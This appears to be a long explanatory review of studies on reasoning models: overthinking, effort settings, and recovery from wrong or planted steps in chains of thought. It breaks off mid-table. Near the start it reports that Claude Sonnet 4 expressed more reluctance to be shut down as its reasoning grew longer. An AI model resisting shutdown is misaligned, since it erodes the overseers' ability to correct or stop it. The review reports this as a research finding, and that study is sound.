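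They used four groups of tasks and found five ways of failing:

| Task group | What went wrong with longer reasoning |
|---|---|
| Simple counting with irrelevant details | Claude models got caught up in the irrelevant details |
| Simple counting with irrelevant details | OpenAI's o-series models applied complex solutions to easy questions that looked like famous puzzles |
| Predicting students' grades | Models relied on plausible but less predictive facts |
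| Logic puzzles with many clues | Models second-guessed their deductions and lost focus |
| Questions about AI safety | Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more reluctance to be shut down |

The counting questions are trivial. For example, a model might have to count the fruits in a prompt that mentions an apple and an orange, along with some sentences about probabilities or a few lines of Python code. Claude Opus 4 got almost all of these right without reasoning. With longer reasoning in the controlled tests, its accuracy dropped to around 85–90% when the irrelevant details were mathematical and about 80% when they were code. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed stable on the mathematical version. On the code version it improved with more reasoning, though it was lower overall.

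o3 had more trouble when a question resembled a well-known puzzle. One prompt began like the birthday paradox, the surprising fact that a group of 23 people has about an even chance of including two with the same birthday. It then asked how many rooms there were, and the answer was one. Models recognized the paradox and tried to apply its solution. Adding irrelevant sentences improved o3's accuracy on such questions, probably because they hid the resemblance.

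In one test, a model had to predict a student's grade from study hours, sleep, stress level and other habits. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with actual grades. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave less weight to study hours and more to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Showing it 8 or 16 other students with their grades largely fixed the problem.

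On the logic puzzles, longer answers were consistently worse in the natural tests. In the controlled tests, Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered, and o3's changes were mostly within the margin of error. Gema and colleagues infer that models are more prone to overthinking when they choose their own length. Another possible explanation is that the longest of five attempts is often the one in which the model got stuck.

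The safety questions measure attitudes rather than accuracy. With more reasoning, the share of answers in which the model accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 72% to 76% for o3. Most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend.

Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to bring out failures, so their results show that thinking longer can make a model less accurate, but not how often it does. The models stayed accurate when they thought longer on ordinary arithmetic tests, including GSM8K.

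### Do models think longer about harder questions?

A model that used its tokens well would write more when a question needed more work. To test this, Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT gave people and reasoning models the same seven types of problem, timing the people and counting the models' tokens. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* reports that the problems people spent longer on also took the models more tokens. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens. ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new one, took the most of both.

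Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, compared DeepSeek-R1's token counts with people's response times. The correlation across types of problem was 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match, but that figure is based on only seven averages. Across single questions within a type, the correlation averaged 0.57.

A match between a model's token counts and people's response times could come partly from reading time, since longer questions take people longer to read. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) adjusted for question length in a test of choosing the best explanation, and gpt-oss-120b's token counts still followed people's response times.

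Critics of the MIT study pointed out that models write long chains even for sums like 2 + 2. One group also changed gpt-oss-120b's effort setting and found almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. Hu and Wang ran gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort on six tasks from the MIT study and found that the setting barely changed how much the models wrote, which likely explains the small effect on accuracy. On arithmetic, the token counts were about the same at all three levels. The setting seems to put an upper limit on length that easy questions never reach.

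This makes experiments with effort settings harder to interpret. If accuracy stays the same after someone raises the setting, the model may not have thought any longer. The setting can make more difference on more demanding prompts, as in Willison's drawing test.

People and models differ more when they are stuck. Wang (2026) reanalyzed the MIT data on the ARC puzzles in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*. On a given puzzle, people's successful attempts took about 27% longer than their failed ones, probably in part because some people gave up early. For the models, failed attempts were longer than successful ones. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the model result compares different models on the same puzzle, and failed attempts may have been longer because weaker models wrote more.

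A program can also set the difficulty exactly, without using people as the yardstick. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, start from an ideal model whose token use grows in proportion to the number of steps a question needs. For such a model, a question with more steps never takes fewer tokens, and two unrelated questions asked together take about as many as the two asked separately:

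$$C(x_1\oplus x_2)\approx C(x_1)+C(x_2)$$

Here $C$ is the average number of reasoning tokens and $x_1\oplus x_2$ is the combined question.

In Zhang and colleagues' opening example, DeepSeek-R1 spent 1,197 tokens on a squaring question and only 817 on a longer question that involved a sum followed by squaring. It was also right less often on the shorter question, 38% of the time against 50%. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight answers per question in their main tests. If they did the same here, the two accuracy figures differ by a single answer.

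The larger tests used 40 questions with 30 versions each, and each version repeated the same operation, such as updating a matrix, one more time than the last. All 11 models wrote more as the number of steps increased, with overall correlations between 0.875 and 0.995. The main exception was the smallest model, a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, which tended to write less on versions of the language questions with more steps.

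Zhang and colleagues then pasted together 250 pairs of unrelated problems from MATH-500. The number of tokens a model used on a pair differed from the sum for the two problems solved separately. The average gap was 32% to 53% of the average sum, depending on the model. Some of that gap is probably random, because the length of a model's reasoning varies a lot between runs.

Better allocation also seems to make models more accurate. Zhang and colleagues further trained four small models on correct solutions, chosen so that the solution to a combined question was about as long as the solutions to its separate questions put together. This raised the models' average scores on six math tests by 3.2 to 5.0 points, compared with 1.7 to 3.0 points for the same training on randomly chosen correct solutions.

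### Larger models solve harder problems but don't write less

In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) tested whether more capable models reach the answer in fewer tokens. They used five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The tasks were adding a list of numbers, checking whether brackets match, deciding whether a string has an even or odd number of ones, and finding the item at a given position in a list. Each task had 100 random problems at each of 12 sizes, from 2 to 500 items.

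For a model with $N$ parameters, the chance of solving a problem with $n$ items fell roughly exponentially toward a floor $p_\infty$:

$$p_N(n)=p_\infty+(p_0-p_\infty)\,e^{-n/\nu_N}$$

$\nu_N$ measures how long a problem the model can handle. When $n=\nu_N$, the chance of success has fallen about 63% of the way from its starting value $p_0$ to the floor. On addition, $\nu_N$ was about 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. It grew roughly as $N^{0.69}$, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 0.85 for the exponent, so doubling a model's size let it handle lists about 1.6 times as long. Larger models could also solve longer problems on the other tasks, but again the gain was less than proportional to size.

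Laber and colleagues also found that longer problems needed longer correct answers. On the task of finding an item in a list, doubling the list made the average correct answer 43% to 48% longer. But larger models' correct answers were not systematically shorter than smaller models'. On the same task, the exponent linking answer length to model size was −0.03, with an interval from −0.32 to 0.25, which is consistent with no effect.

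Laber and colleagues offer two explanations. Adding 200 numbers takes about 200 steps whatever the model's size, and training rewards right answers without rewarding short ones. Distillation may be another cause, since all five models learned to reason from R1's chains and may have copied their typical length as well. Hu and Wang mention related evidence that distilled models' token counts track difficulty for humans much less closely, with an average correlation of 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models that taught them.

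On Omni-MATH, OpenAI's o3-mini at medium effort was more accurate than o1-mini, though their reasoning chains were about the same length. A better model can also write less, as GPT-6 Astra did compared with GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks.

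## What happens when a model's first reasoning step is wrong?

A model whose first reasoning step is wrong is much more likely to give a wrong final answer. Sometimes the mistake causes the failure, and sometimes the question is too hard for the model to answer from any starting point. Experiments that separate these causes mostly find that a wrong first step does lower accuracy, but by less than the best-known figures suggest.

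### Forcing an answer after the first step

Those figures come from *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had two small reasoning models, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B, write 64 chains of thought for each of the 60 questions in the 2024 and 2025 AIME. They counted a new step wherever a model wrote "Alternatively," which often marks a change of approach. They rejected "Wait" as a marker because models write it too often and for too many reasons.

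The first step is therefore everything before the first "Alternatively." In a set of faulty first steps that Liao and colleagues later collected, the average length was 1,355 tokens, which is closer to a whole first attempt at the problem than to a single line of working.

Liao and colleagues judged a first step by cutting the reasoning chain right after it, closing the thinking phase and making the model answer at once. If that answer was right, they counted the step as correct. They then checked whether the full chain had ended with the right answer. They excluded questions that a model got right in all 64 chains or wrong in all 64, which left 38 questions for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 37 for Qwen3-8B.

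Final accuracy was 40% lower on average when the first step was wrong. The drop was 43% on the questions that were hardest for the model and 33% on the easiest. The correlation between a correct first step and a correct final answer was 0.60. Liao and colleagues concluded that reasoning models correct themselves less well than people have claimed.

### A wrong step or a hard question?

A correlation of 0.60 looks like strong evidence that the first step decides the outcome, but differences in difficulty can produce it on their own. In a made-up example, half the questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a right first step and a separate 90% chance of a right final answer. The other half are hard, and both chances are 10%. The first step has no influence on the answer here. Both are right in 41% of chains, the average of 0.9² and 0.1², and each is right in 50%, so the correlation is

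$$r=\frac{0.41-0.5\times 0.5}{0.5\times 0.5}=0.64$$

The comparison by difficulty is better evidence. Liao and colleagues sorted the questions into three bands by how often the model solved them. In the hardest band, it solved each question at most 33% of the time. If the first step had no influence, chains with right and wrong first steps would both score between 0 and 33%, so the gap between them could not exceed 33 points. The measured gap was 43, assuming the figure is in percentage points, as it is elsewhere in the paper, so difficulty can't explain all of it. In the easiest band, the gap was 33 points, which is the most that difficulty alone could produce, and only in an extreme case.

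A first step can also be labeled "wrong" without containing a mistake, because the model may be forced to answer before it has finished working. One published example asks for the number of ways to color the 12 line segments of a two-by-two grid. The model counts the segments correctly, considers treating them as points in a graph, doubts that this will help and breaks off. Human annotators marked the graph idea as one of two mistakes, but the larger problem is that the model hasn't started solving the puzzle. A correct first step already contains enough to give the answer, so the 40% gap partly reflects the difference between chains that have solved the problem and chains that haven't yet.

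### One changed number

In their second test, Liao and colleagues kept the question the same and varied the model's first reasoning step. To create that step, they took summaries that a model had written after its reasoning, kept those that ended in the right answer, and removed the boxed result and any sentence that gave the answer away. In a second version, they changed the answer by 1 or 10 where it still appeared in the working. They placed each version inside the model's thinking phase, added the word "Alternatively" and let the model continue.

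In one problem, the answer is *m* + *n*, where *m*/*n* is a length in a triangle. The working correctly reaches 100/13. One version then adds 100 and 13 to get 113, while the altered version gets 103.

| | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after the correct version | 94.8% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy after the altered version | 28.5% | 37.0% |
| Further tokens after the correct version | 946 | 7,930 |
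| Further tokens after the altered version | 1,120 | 8,087 |

The wrong number caused these drops, not difficulty, because the questions are the same and the texts differ only in a number. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B seems to have mostly relied on the text, since it wrote only about 1,000 more tokens and its accuracy depended heavily on which version it received. Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,000 more tokens and still missed the answer 29% of the time when given a correct solution. It probably reworked much of the problem, so the number in the text, right or wrong, affected its accuracy less.

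However, the test doesn't closely reproduce a wrong first step. The altered text is a finished solution with an error in its last line, while a real first step is meandering, tentative and often incomplete. The experiment therefore mainly measures whether a model rechecks work that looks complete. Whether the work looks complete may matter a great deal, since Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, planted a wrong answer partway through a chain and found that final accuracy barely changed.

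Liao and colleagues also didn't report how often the models solved these questions with no first step, so the gap between the two versions combines the harm from a wrong solution with the help from a right one.

### Faulty first steps that models wrote themselves

The LaBoR benchmark avoids both problems. It uses first steps that a model actually wrote, and it compares a model that continues from a faulty step with the same model starting from the question alone.

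R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote up to eight first steps for each of about 100 competition questions, and 667 of these steps ended in "Alternatively." Liao and colleagues discarded the steps from which the model could already give the right answer, leaving 495. They then had both this model and the 14-billion-parameter version continue from each remaining step, and discarded the step if either model reached the right answer. This left 301 steps, from which they randomly picked one per question, for a final set of 53.

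Eight open-weight reasoning models received faulty first steps inside the thinking phase, so that they would treat the text as their own. Most models scored 3.7 to 11.4 points lower than they did from the question alone. The largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, had the highest score, 47.2%, and the faulty step didn't lower it. Models wrote more tokens when they started from a faulty step.

With 53 questions, each question is worth 1.9 points, so the drops amount to between two and six questions. Two models that other developers had trained further from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost 9.4 and 9.5 points, compared with 3.7 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B itself. That is five questions each compared with two, a difference too small to show that the extra training made them more fragile.

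These drops are far below 40%, although the selection favored large ones. Every step in the set had already led two models to fail, so a typical faulty first step should do less harm. However, two things may have made the drops smaller. The questions are hard enough that a model has few right answers to lose, and larger models may easily spot mistakes made by a model with 7 billion parameters.

LaBoR can't test the leading closed models properly, because their APIs don't let users write into the thinking phase. Liao and colleagues instead put the faulty step in the prompt for o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the results didn't match the main pattern. These runs are weak evidence about recovery, because a model may treat a step in the prompt as part of the question.

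### Cutting failed chains at successive points

Experimenters can also take a reasoning chain that ended in a wrong answer, keep only its opening, and have the model continue from there many times. Repeating this with longer openings shows how the model's success rate changes as more of the original chain is kept.

In *ParaThinker*, Wen, Su and colleagues (2025) tested R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on the 2024 AIME. They kept the first 0 to 1,600 tokens of reasoning chains that had failed and sampled 16 continuations from each opening. Accuracy fell as the openings got longer. They called this "Tunnel Vision" and argued that early tokens commit a model to a line of reasoning it can't leave.

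The method guarantees some decline in the success rate, whatever caused the failure. A cut at the very end of a failed chain leaves nothing to change, so the success rate there is zero. The useful information is how early and how steeply the curve falls.

In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) used 131 MATH-500 questions that R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and four further-trained versions of it had each answered both correctly and incorrectly at least once in 32 tries. The original model was right 50.3% of the time when given only the question, 38.3% when also given the first 30% of a wrong chain of reasoning, and 70.3% when given the first 30% of a correct one.

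This comparison separates the harm from a wrong opening from the help of a correct one, which Liao and colleagues' first two tests did not do. Correct and wrong openings differ by 32 points here, with 12 points due to harm from the wrong opening and 20 to help from the correct one. A model that had written almost a third of a failing chain kept about three-quarters of its original chance of success.

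Kim and colleagues' average curve declines gradually, but a single chain's chance of success can drop suddenly. Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, cut failed Qwen3-4B chains on the 2026 AIME at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from each point. In the chains they show, the success rate was high for early cuts, then dropped sharply and stayed low. The two results are compatible because averaging chains that drop at different points produces a gradual decline.

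The token limit in Jeon and colleagues' experiment may also have contributed to the low success from late cuts. The opening and its continuation together had to fit within the original limit, so a late cut left the model less room to find its mistake and start again, even if it was capable of doing so.

A single token can sharply lower a model's chance of reaching the right answer. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance of success after each token in a reasoning chain by sampling 64 continuations. They flagged a token when the estimate fell by at least 18 percentage points, and required a larger drop where the estimate was noisier. In one chain, Llama-3.1-8B had to break 1,092 into its prime factors (2, 2, 3, 7 and 13). It wrote a second 7 instead of the 3, and most continuations after that token gave a wrong answer.

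To confirm that these tokens caused the failures, Ko and colleagues resampled failed chains from just before and just after the first flagged token. On a set of school math problems, Llama-3.1-8B was right 60% of the time when it restarted before the token and 23% when it restarted after it.

Of the 358 chains with at least one flagged token, 32.4% still ended with the right answer. In one Qwen3-4B chain on an AIME problem, the chance of success fell to 0.16, then rose to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and redid its arithmetic. All the models in this study ran without a thinking phase, so the exact figures may not apply to reasoning models.

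Reasoning models are also less likely to repeat a wrong answer than a right one when they redo the end of their reasoning. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning chains from five models after 75% of their length and had the models write the rest again. They compared right and wrong chains for the same question to control for difficulty. Depending on the model and test, the new ending repeated a right answer 45% to 96% of the time but a wrong answer only 14% to 62% of the time. The models therefore often changed a wrong answer even after keeping three-quarters of the chain that led to it, though the new answer wasn't necessarily right.

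### Restarting just before the mistake

Removing an early mistake should rescue a reasoning chain if the mistake caused the failure, but it won't help much if the question is simply too hard. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*. Gemini 3 Pro, with human checks, marked the first invalid passage in each chain, and the model then continued several times from the last valid one. Slightly more than 20% of the failed chains reached the right answer at least once. For the rest, every new attempt failed, probably because the question was beyond the model or the reasoning had gone wrong before the marked mistake.

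Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, cut models' reasoning on hard math problems at different points and had the models continue from there. A judge model given the right answers marked the first wrong commitment in each chain, such as an unjustified assumption that steered everything after it. For gpt-oss-20b, 17.5% of continuations succeeded when the cut removed the commitment, compared with 6.7% when the cut came later, at a point where the model was already trying to check its work. The commitment did harm, but more than 80% of continuations failed even without it, which points to the problems' difficulty as the larger cause of failure.

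### How early do chains go wrong?

Both studies found that mistakes often come early. Zhu and colleagues placed more than 85% of first errors in the first 30% of the chain, and Chen and colleagues found 44.4% of wrong commitments in the first fifth.

These percentages exaggerate how early the mistakes are, because failed chains continue long after the mistake. An error at token 1,500 is halfway through a chain that ends at token 3,000, but only 15% of the way through one that continues to token 10,000. Zhu and colleagues found that most of the extra length in failed chains comes after the first error.

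*The First Few Tokens Are All You Need* seems to contradict Liao and colleagues. For each question, this 2025 study took one correct and one incorrect chain of reasoning and sampled 32 continuations from every token. Continuations from the early steps of both chains had similar success rates, and the rates diverged only later, where most of the errors arose. But the chains came from general-purpose models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a Qwen math model, which typically write much shorter answers than reasoning models. The opening steps of such an answer may mostly set up the problem, while a first step in Liao and colleagues' sense is often a full attempt at it.

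*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) found that errors early in a chain of reasoning carried through to the answer 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for late errors. The difficulty of the task had a larger effect than the position of the error.

### When the first step is right

Liao and colleagues found that the models wrote about as much after a correct first step as after a wrong one. Much of the text after a correct step was unnecessary, since that step already contained enough to give the right answer.

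Continuing to write after reaching a right answer uses more tokens but rarely loses the answer. Zhou and colleagues found 379 chains in which R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had a right answer within its first 2,048 tokens on MATH-500. They had the model continue four times from that point in each chain, and accuracy fell by 3.6 points on average. In 348 of the 379 cases, all four continuations kept the right answer. The losses came mostly from a few problems. When the original chain had ended in a wrong answer, the new continuations kept the right one 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the other chains.

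*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) reports a less favorable result. Over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one correct line of thought, often an early one that the model had abandoned. Zhou and colleagues, however, started from chains that already had the right answer, while the 70% figure counts responses with any approach that could have led to it. A wrong response in which the model drops a promising idea after a few lines counts toward the 70%, but Zhou and colleagues' test includes it only if the model could already have answered correctly at that point.

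## Do models recover from errors planted in their reasoning?

Models usually recover when an experimenter changes a single step of their reasoning on a problem they can solve. They often fail when a long passage of irrelevant or wrong reasoning replaces the start of their reasoning. Two studies each tested one of these situations, and their conclusions seem to contradict each other.

Planting an error, as Liao and colleagues did by changing a number, keeps the question the same, so differences in difficulty don't affect the comparison. But the planted text may not resemble anything the model would have written.

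### A bad opening

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, wrote the beginning of the chain of thought for the model. They put a passage into the thinking phase, left the phase open and let the model continue. They used four kinds of passage:

| Opening | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Rambling | Filler phrases with nothing about the question | 15 texts written by hand |
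| Irrelevant | Reasoning about a completely different question | Models' chains for other questions in the test |
| Misdirecting | Reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question | Models' chains for questions that o4-mini had altered |
| Incorrect | Reasoning about the right question that ends in a wrong answer | Chains from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that makes many mistakes |

For example, one question describes a polynomial of degree 5 and asks for its value at 8. The correct answer is 3/56. The misdirecting passage instead calculates the value at 6 of a polynomial of degree 3. The incorrect passage is about the original question but confidently states that the answer is 1/9.

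The test covered 2,064 questions in math, science and programming. The main models were five distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues first had the models judge each passage without solving the question. Most models recognized rambling and irrelevant passages as unhelpful, and larger models did so more accurately. Incorrect passages were much harder to recognize. The models could solve many of these questions from scratch but often failed to notice that a given solution was wrong. They were better at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting incorrect ones, so they may tend to approve any reasoning that is on topic.

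Recognizing a bad passage did not help models much when the passage was in their own chain of thought. All four kinds of passage lowered accuracy, in the worst case by a relative 92%, which would take a model from 80% to about 6%. Irrelevant passages, incorrect passages and full-length misdirecting passages reduced accuracy most.

Larger models did worse than smaller ones when the planted text was the first 10% of an irrelevant chain. The smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest, and two other families of reasoning models, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep, showed a similar pattern. Yang and colleagues read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures. In 28, the model kept working on the planted topic. In 29, it questioned its work at least once, but it only rechecked a step within the wrong problem. When the same model succeeded, it most often noticed that it was answering a different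 question from the one in the prompt. Nine of the 30 successes came later, when the model worked through the real question in its visible answer, and five were lucky guesses.

The full-length passages are a hard test because they look like finished work, as do the altered solutions in Liao and colleagues' experiment. The short irrelevant openings are better evidence of whether models recover from early errors, because they leave nearly all the reasoning to do.

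### One changed step

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open-weight reasoning models in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They took chains of thought that had led each model to right answers and cut each chain at about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of its length. They changed the last step before each cut and had the same model continue eight times. The problems were 1,157 math, science and logic questions that all nine models had solved. With seven kinds of change, this produced about 2.9 million chains.

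Six of the changes affected one step, and the seventh reworded everything the model had written so far. The table shows how much each one lengthened or shortened the chain of thought for three of the models, leaving out the planted text itself:

| Change | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step written by another model | +14% | +1% | +8% |
| Rewording of the whole chain so far | −37% | −62% | −44% |
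| Paragraph from Wikipedia | +665% | +54% | +167% |
| Random characters scattered through the step | +111% | +6% | +6% |
| Wrong step | +32% | +10% | +16% |
| Invented mathematical "fact" | +66% | +15% | +18% |
| First sentence of reasoning on another topic | +146% | +22% | +35% |

In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a number that is 12 less than nine times the original. (The answer is 64.) When a Wikipedia paragraph about the US government and slavery appeared in the middle of its reasoning, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote that this was about the Civil War and returned to the problem. When the planted sentence was about bias in machine learning, the model wrote about facial recognition for a few sentences before noticing it had gone off track.

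The models nearly always recovered on all three kinds of problem. Early changes did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model was the weakest. With a wrong step planted 30% of the way through the reasoning on the logic problems, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B answered 63.4% correctly, the 7-billion-parameter version 94.2% and QwQ-32B 99.8%. Von Recum and colleagues then planted five wrong steps in a row, with one paragraph of the model's reasoning between them. Accuracy fell to 45.6%, 84.9% and 99.1%, respectively.

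The headline measure makes recovery look a little better than it is. A problem counts as solved if at least five of the eight continuations are right. If each continuation has a chance $p$ of being right, the chance of passing is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{8}\binom{8}{k}p^{k}(1-p)^{8-k}$$

For $p=0.8$ this comes to 0.94, so a model that now fails one time in five would seem to have lost only 6 points. The logic figures above count every continuation separately and don't have this problem. Scores also stayed high under a stricter rule that required all eight continuations to be correct.

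Recovery could take a lot of extra text. The Wikipedia paragraph made the chain about 2.6 times as long for the median model. It added about as much text when it came 90% of the way through as when it came at 10%, which suggests that the models often went back over the problem even when they had nearly finished. Wrong steps added much less text. Phi-4-reasoning-plus was an exception, because its chains grew roughly fivefold even after a harmless correct step. The interruption itself seems to have caused most of that model's extra writing.

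### Expressions of doubt

After a change, the models often wrote something like "Wait, no" or wrote that they needed to get back to the problem. To measure this, Von Recum and colleagues had a language model classify each of the next 20 sentences. In undisturbed reasoning, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about what came before. The share rose sharply right after most changes and returned to normal within about five sentences. The share was slightly higher in chains that later reached the right answer.

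Rewording had the opposite effect. A general-purpose model reworded the reasoning chain up to that point, which removed much of the hedging and left only 6.8% of the reworded sentences expressing doubt. The reasoning model then continued in the same confident tone, expressing doubt in 7.6% of sentences. Its chains were usually much shorter, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change, including the planted errors.

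Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is an important part of how models recover. The rewording experiment fits that view but can't prove it, because it changed more than the amount of doubt. It replaced the whole chain so far, while the other changes altered one step. In a check of 100 rewritten chains from each subject, 2% to 8% no longer contained equivalent reasoning, so lost content may explain part of the drop.

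To recover, a model also has to question the right thing. In the failures that Yang and colleagues read, the model nearly always stopped to question itself, but it questioned a detail of the wrong problem. In von Recum and colleagues' experiment, the chain of reasoning still contained the model's earlier work on the real question, so a model that looked back could return to something correct.

### Finding the mistake in someone else's reasoning

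Recovery requires a model to notice that something is wrong, and researchers can test that separately. BIG-Bench Mistake is a set of worked solutions in which the model must find the first wrong step. Von Recum and colleagues ran it on several models, including the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters. The figures are percentages of solutions in which the model found the right step:

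| Task | Qwen3 Instruct | Qwen3 Thinking | GPT-4 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing sequences of brackets | 15.2 | 38.1 | 17.1 | 88.7 |
| Ordering objects from clues | 57.2 | 76.8 | 40.7 | 82.7 |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 76.0 | 76.4 | 44.0 | 91.0 |
| Tracking objects as people swap them | 82.9 | 83.8 | 62.3 | 92.0 |
| Sorting words alphabetically | 2.8 | 50.8 | 35.0 | 64.3 |

In the matched comparison between the two Qwen3 models, the Thinking version scored higher by about 20 points or more on three tasks and about the same on the other two. The word-sorting gap probably overstates the effect of reasoning, since the non-Thinking version's 2.8% is far below GPT-4's score and looks more like trouble with the task's format than an inability to sort words. The gap between GPT-4 and o3 is weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning, because o3 is two years newer.

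Reasoning training does not guarantee that a model will be good at finding errors. R1-Distill-Llama-70B found the mistake in only 25.0% of the ordering problems, fewer than GPT-4 did. A model that can find an error when asked may still fail to recover from one, as Yang and colleagues showed in their experiment with irrelevant passages.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) is closer to ordinary use because it examined failures that arose during the models' own reasoning, with no planted text. On MATH-500, thinking models reached the right answer after 40.8% of detected failures and instruct models after 17.8%. On LogiQA2, a logic test, the instruct models recovered more often and were more accurate overall.

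### Why the two studies disagree

Yang and colleagues' experiment differs from von Recum and colleagues' in several ways at once:

| | Yang and colleagues | Von Recum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text | A passage, up to a complete chain | Usually one step |
| Position | The very beginning | After 10% to 90% of the chain |
| Model's own reasoning before it | None | Correct work on the question |
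| Problems | A fixed set, including ones the models often fail | Only problems that every model had solved |

Von Recum and colleagues object that the earlier setup is less realistic and resembles an attack through the prompt, because it uses none of the model's own reasoning. They describe the difference fairly, but this doesn't show which feature causes the failures. Other experiments come closer to changing these features one at a time.

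*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) is the best of these studies for this purpose. Li and Goyal planted a distracting passage in the chains of 15 open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The passage was a fifth of the model's own reasoning about a different question, so it had the model's usual style but the wrong subject. They inserted it at the start of the chain, or 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the way through.

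For their main comparison, Li and Goyal used questions that all 15 models had answered correctly eight times out of eight, so any failure came from the distraction or from chance. Even on these easy questions, the models reached the right answer on only 74.9% of the math questions and 59.1% of the programming ones. QwQ-32B recovered on 79.7% of the math questions, although it was close to perfect in von Recum and colleagues' tests. Much of that difference probably comes from the length of the planted text, which was a whole passage in one experiment and a sentence or a paragraph in the other.

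The distraction's position also mattered, with the most damage at the very start of the chain and much less at the 20% mark. This is surprising because reasoning models usually only restate the question in their first paragraph. Li and Goyal then repeated the test but left the model's first paragraph in place before the distraction. Recovery rose above 83.5% for 13 of the 15 models. The other two, LIMO-32B and AM-Thinking-32B, improved but stayed below 60%.

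That result largely reconciles the two studies. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the models never restated the question in their chain of thought, and the text they continued often restated a different question. In von Recum and colleagues' experiment, even the earliest cut came after the first tenth of the chain, so the chain usually included the restatement already.

Li and Goyal's results also support Yang and colleagues' finding about size. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest average score on the math benchmarks, 82.6%, but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9% and recovered 98.4% of the time. These two models differ in training as well as size. But among three Qwen models distilled from R1, the 7-billion-parameter version recovered slightly more often (73.5%) than the 32-billion one (69.8%), and the 1.5-billion one recovered least often (60.6%). Larger models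 are thus better at dealing with a wrong step, but not reliably better at abandoning a passage about the wrong question.

### Does it matter who wrote the text?

Whether the surrounding reasoning is the model's own matters for some models and hardly at all for others. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, tested this directly. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, Llama 3.1 405B inserted an error, and the model finished the solution. In a second version, the opening came from a different model. The table gives the percentage of right answers on the GSM8K school math problems:

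| Model | No error | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 |

Only QwQ, an early reasoning model, did much worse when the opening text came from another model. Silver and colleagues read its answers and found that it often didn't start its usual self-checking unless the opening was in its own style. R1 started checking whichever model wrote the opening. The two general-purpose models, Llama and Qwen 2.5, recovered less than half the time with either kind of opening.

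Von Recum and colleagues also switched models partway through a chain. QwQ-32B solved 97.1% of the problems when it continued chains begun by the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 99.3% when it continued its own. The small model solved 67.1% when it continued QwQ's chains and 65.3% when it continued its own. The small model had learned to write long reasoning chains much like QwQ's, so QwQ's trouble in the other study may come more from unfamiliar style than from another model having written the chain. In both studies, which model continued the reasoning generally mattered far more than which model started it.

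### One wrong step on school math

If long passages at the start are what derail models, then a single wrong step in an easy problem should do little harm. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, provide a test of that on 13 models, from 3 billion parameters to the large closed ones. They gave each model the first part of a worked solution to a GSM8K problem and had it finish. They planted five kinds of fault, with 100 problems for each. The table shows accuracy with the correct opening and then with the faulty one:

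| Model | Wrong calculation | Changed units |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80 → 22 | 83 → 50 |
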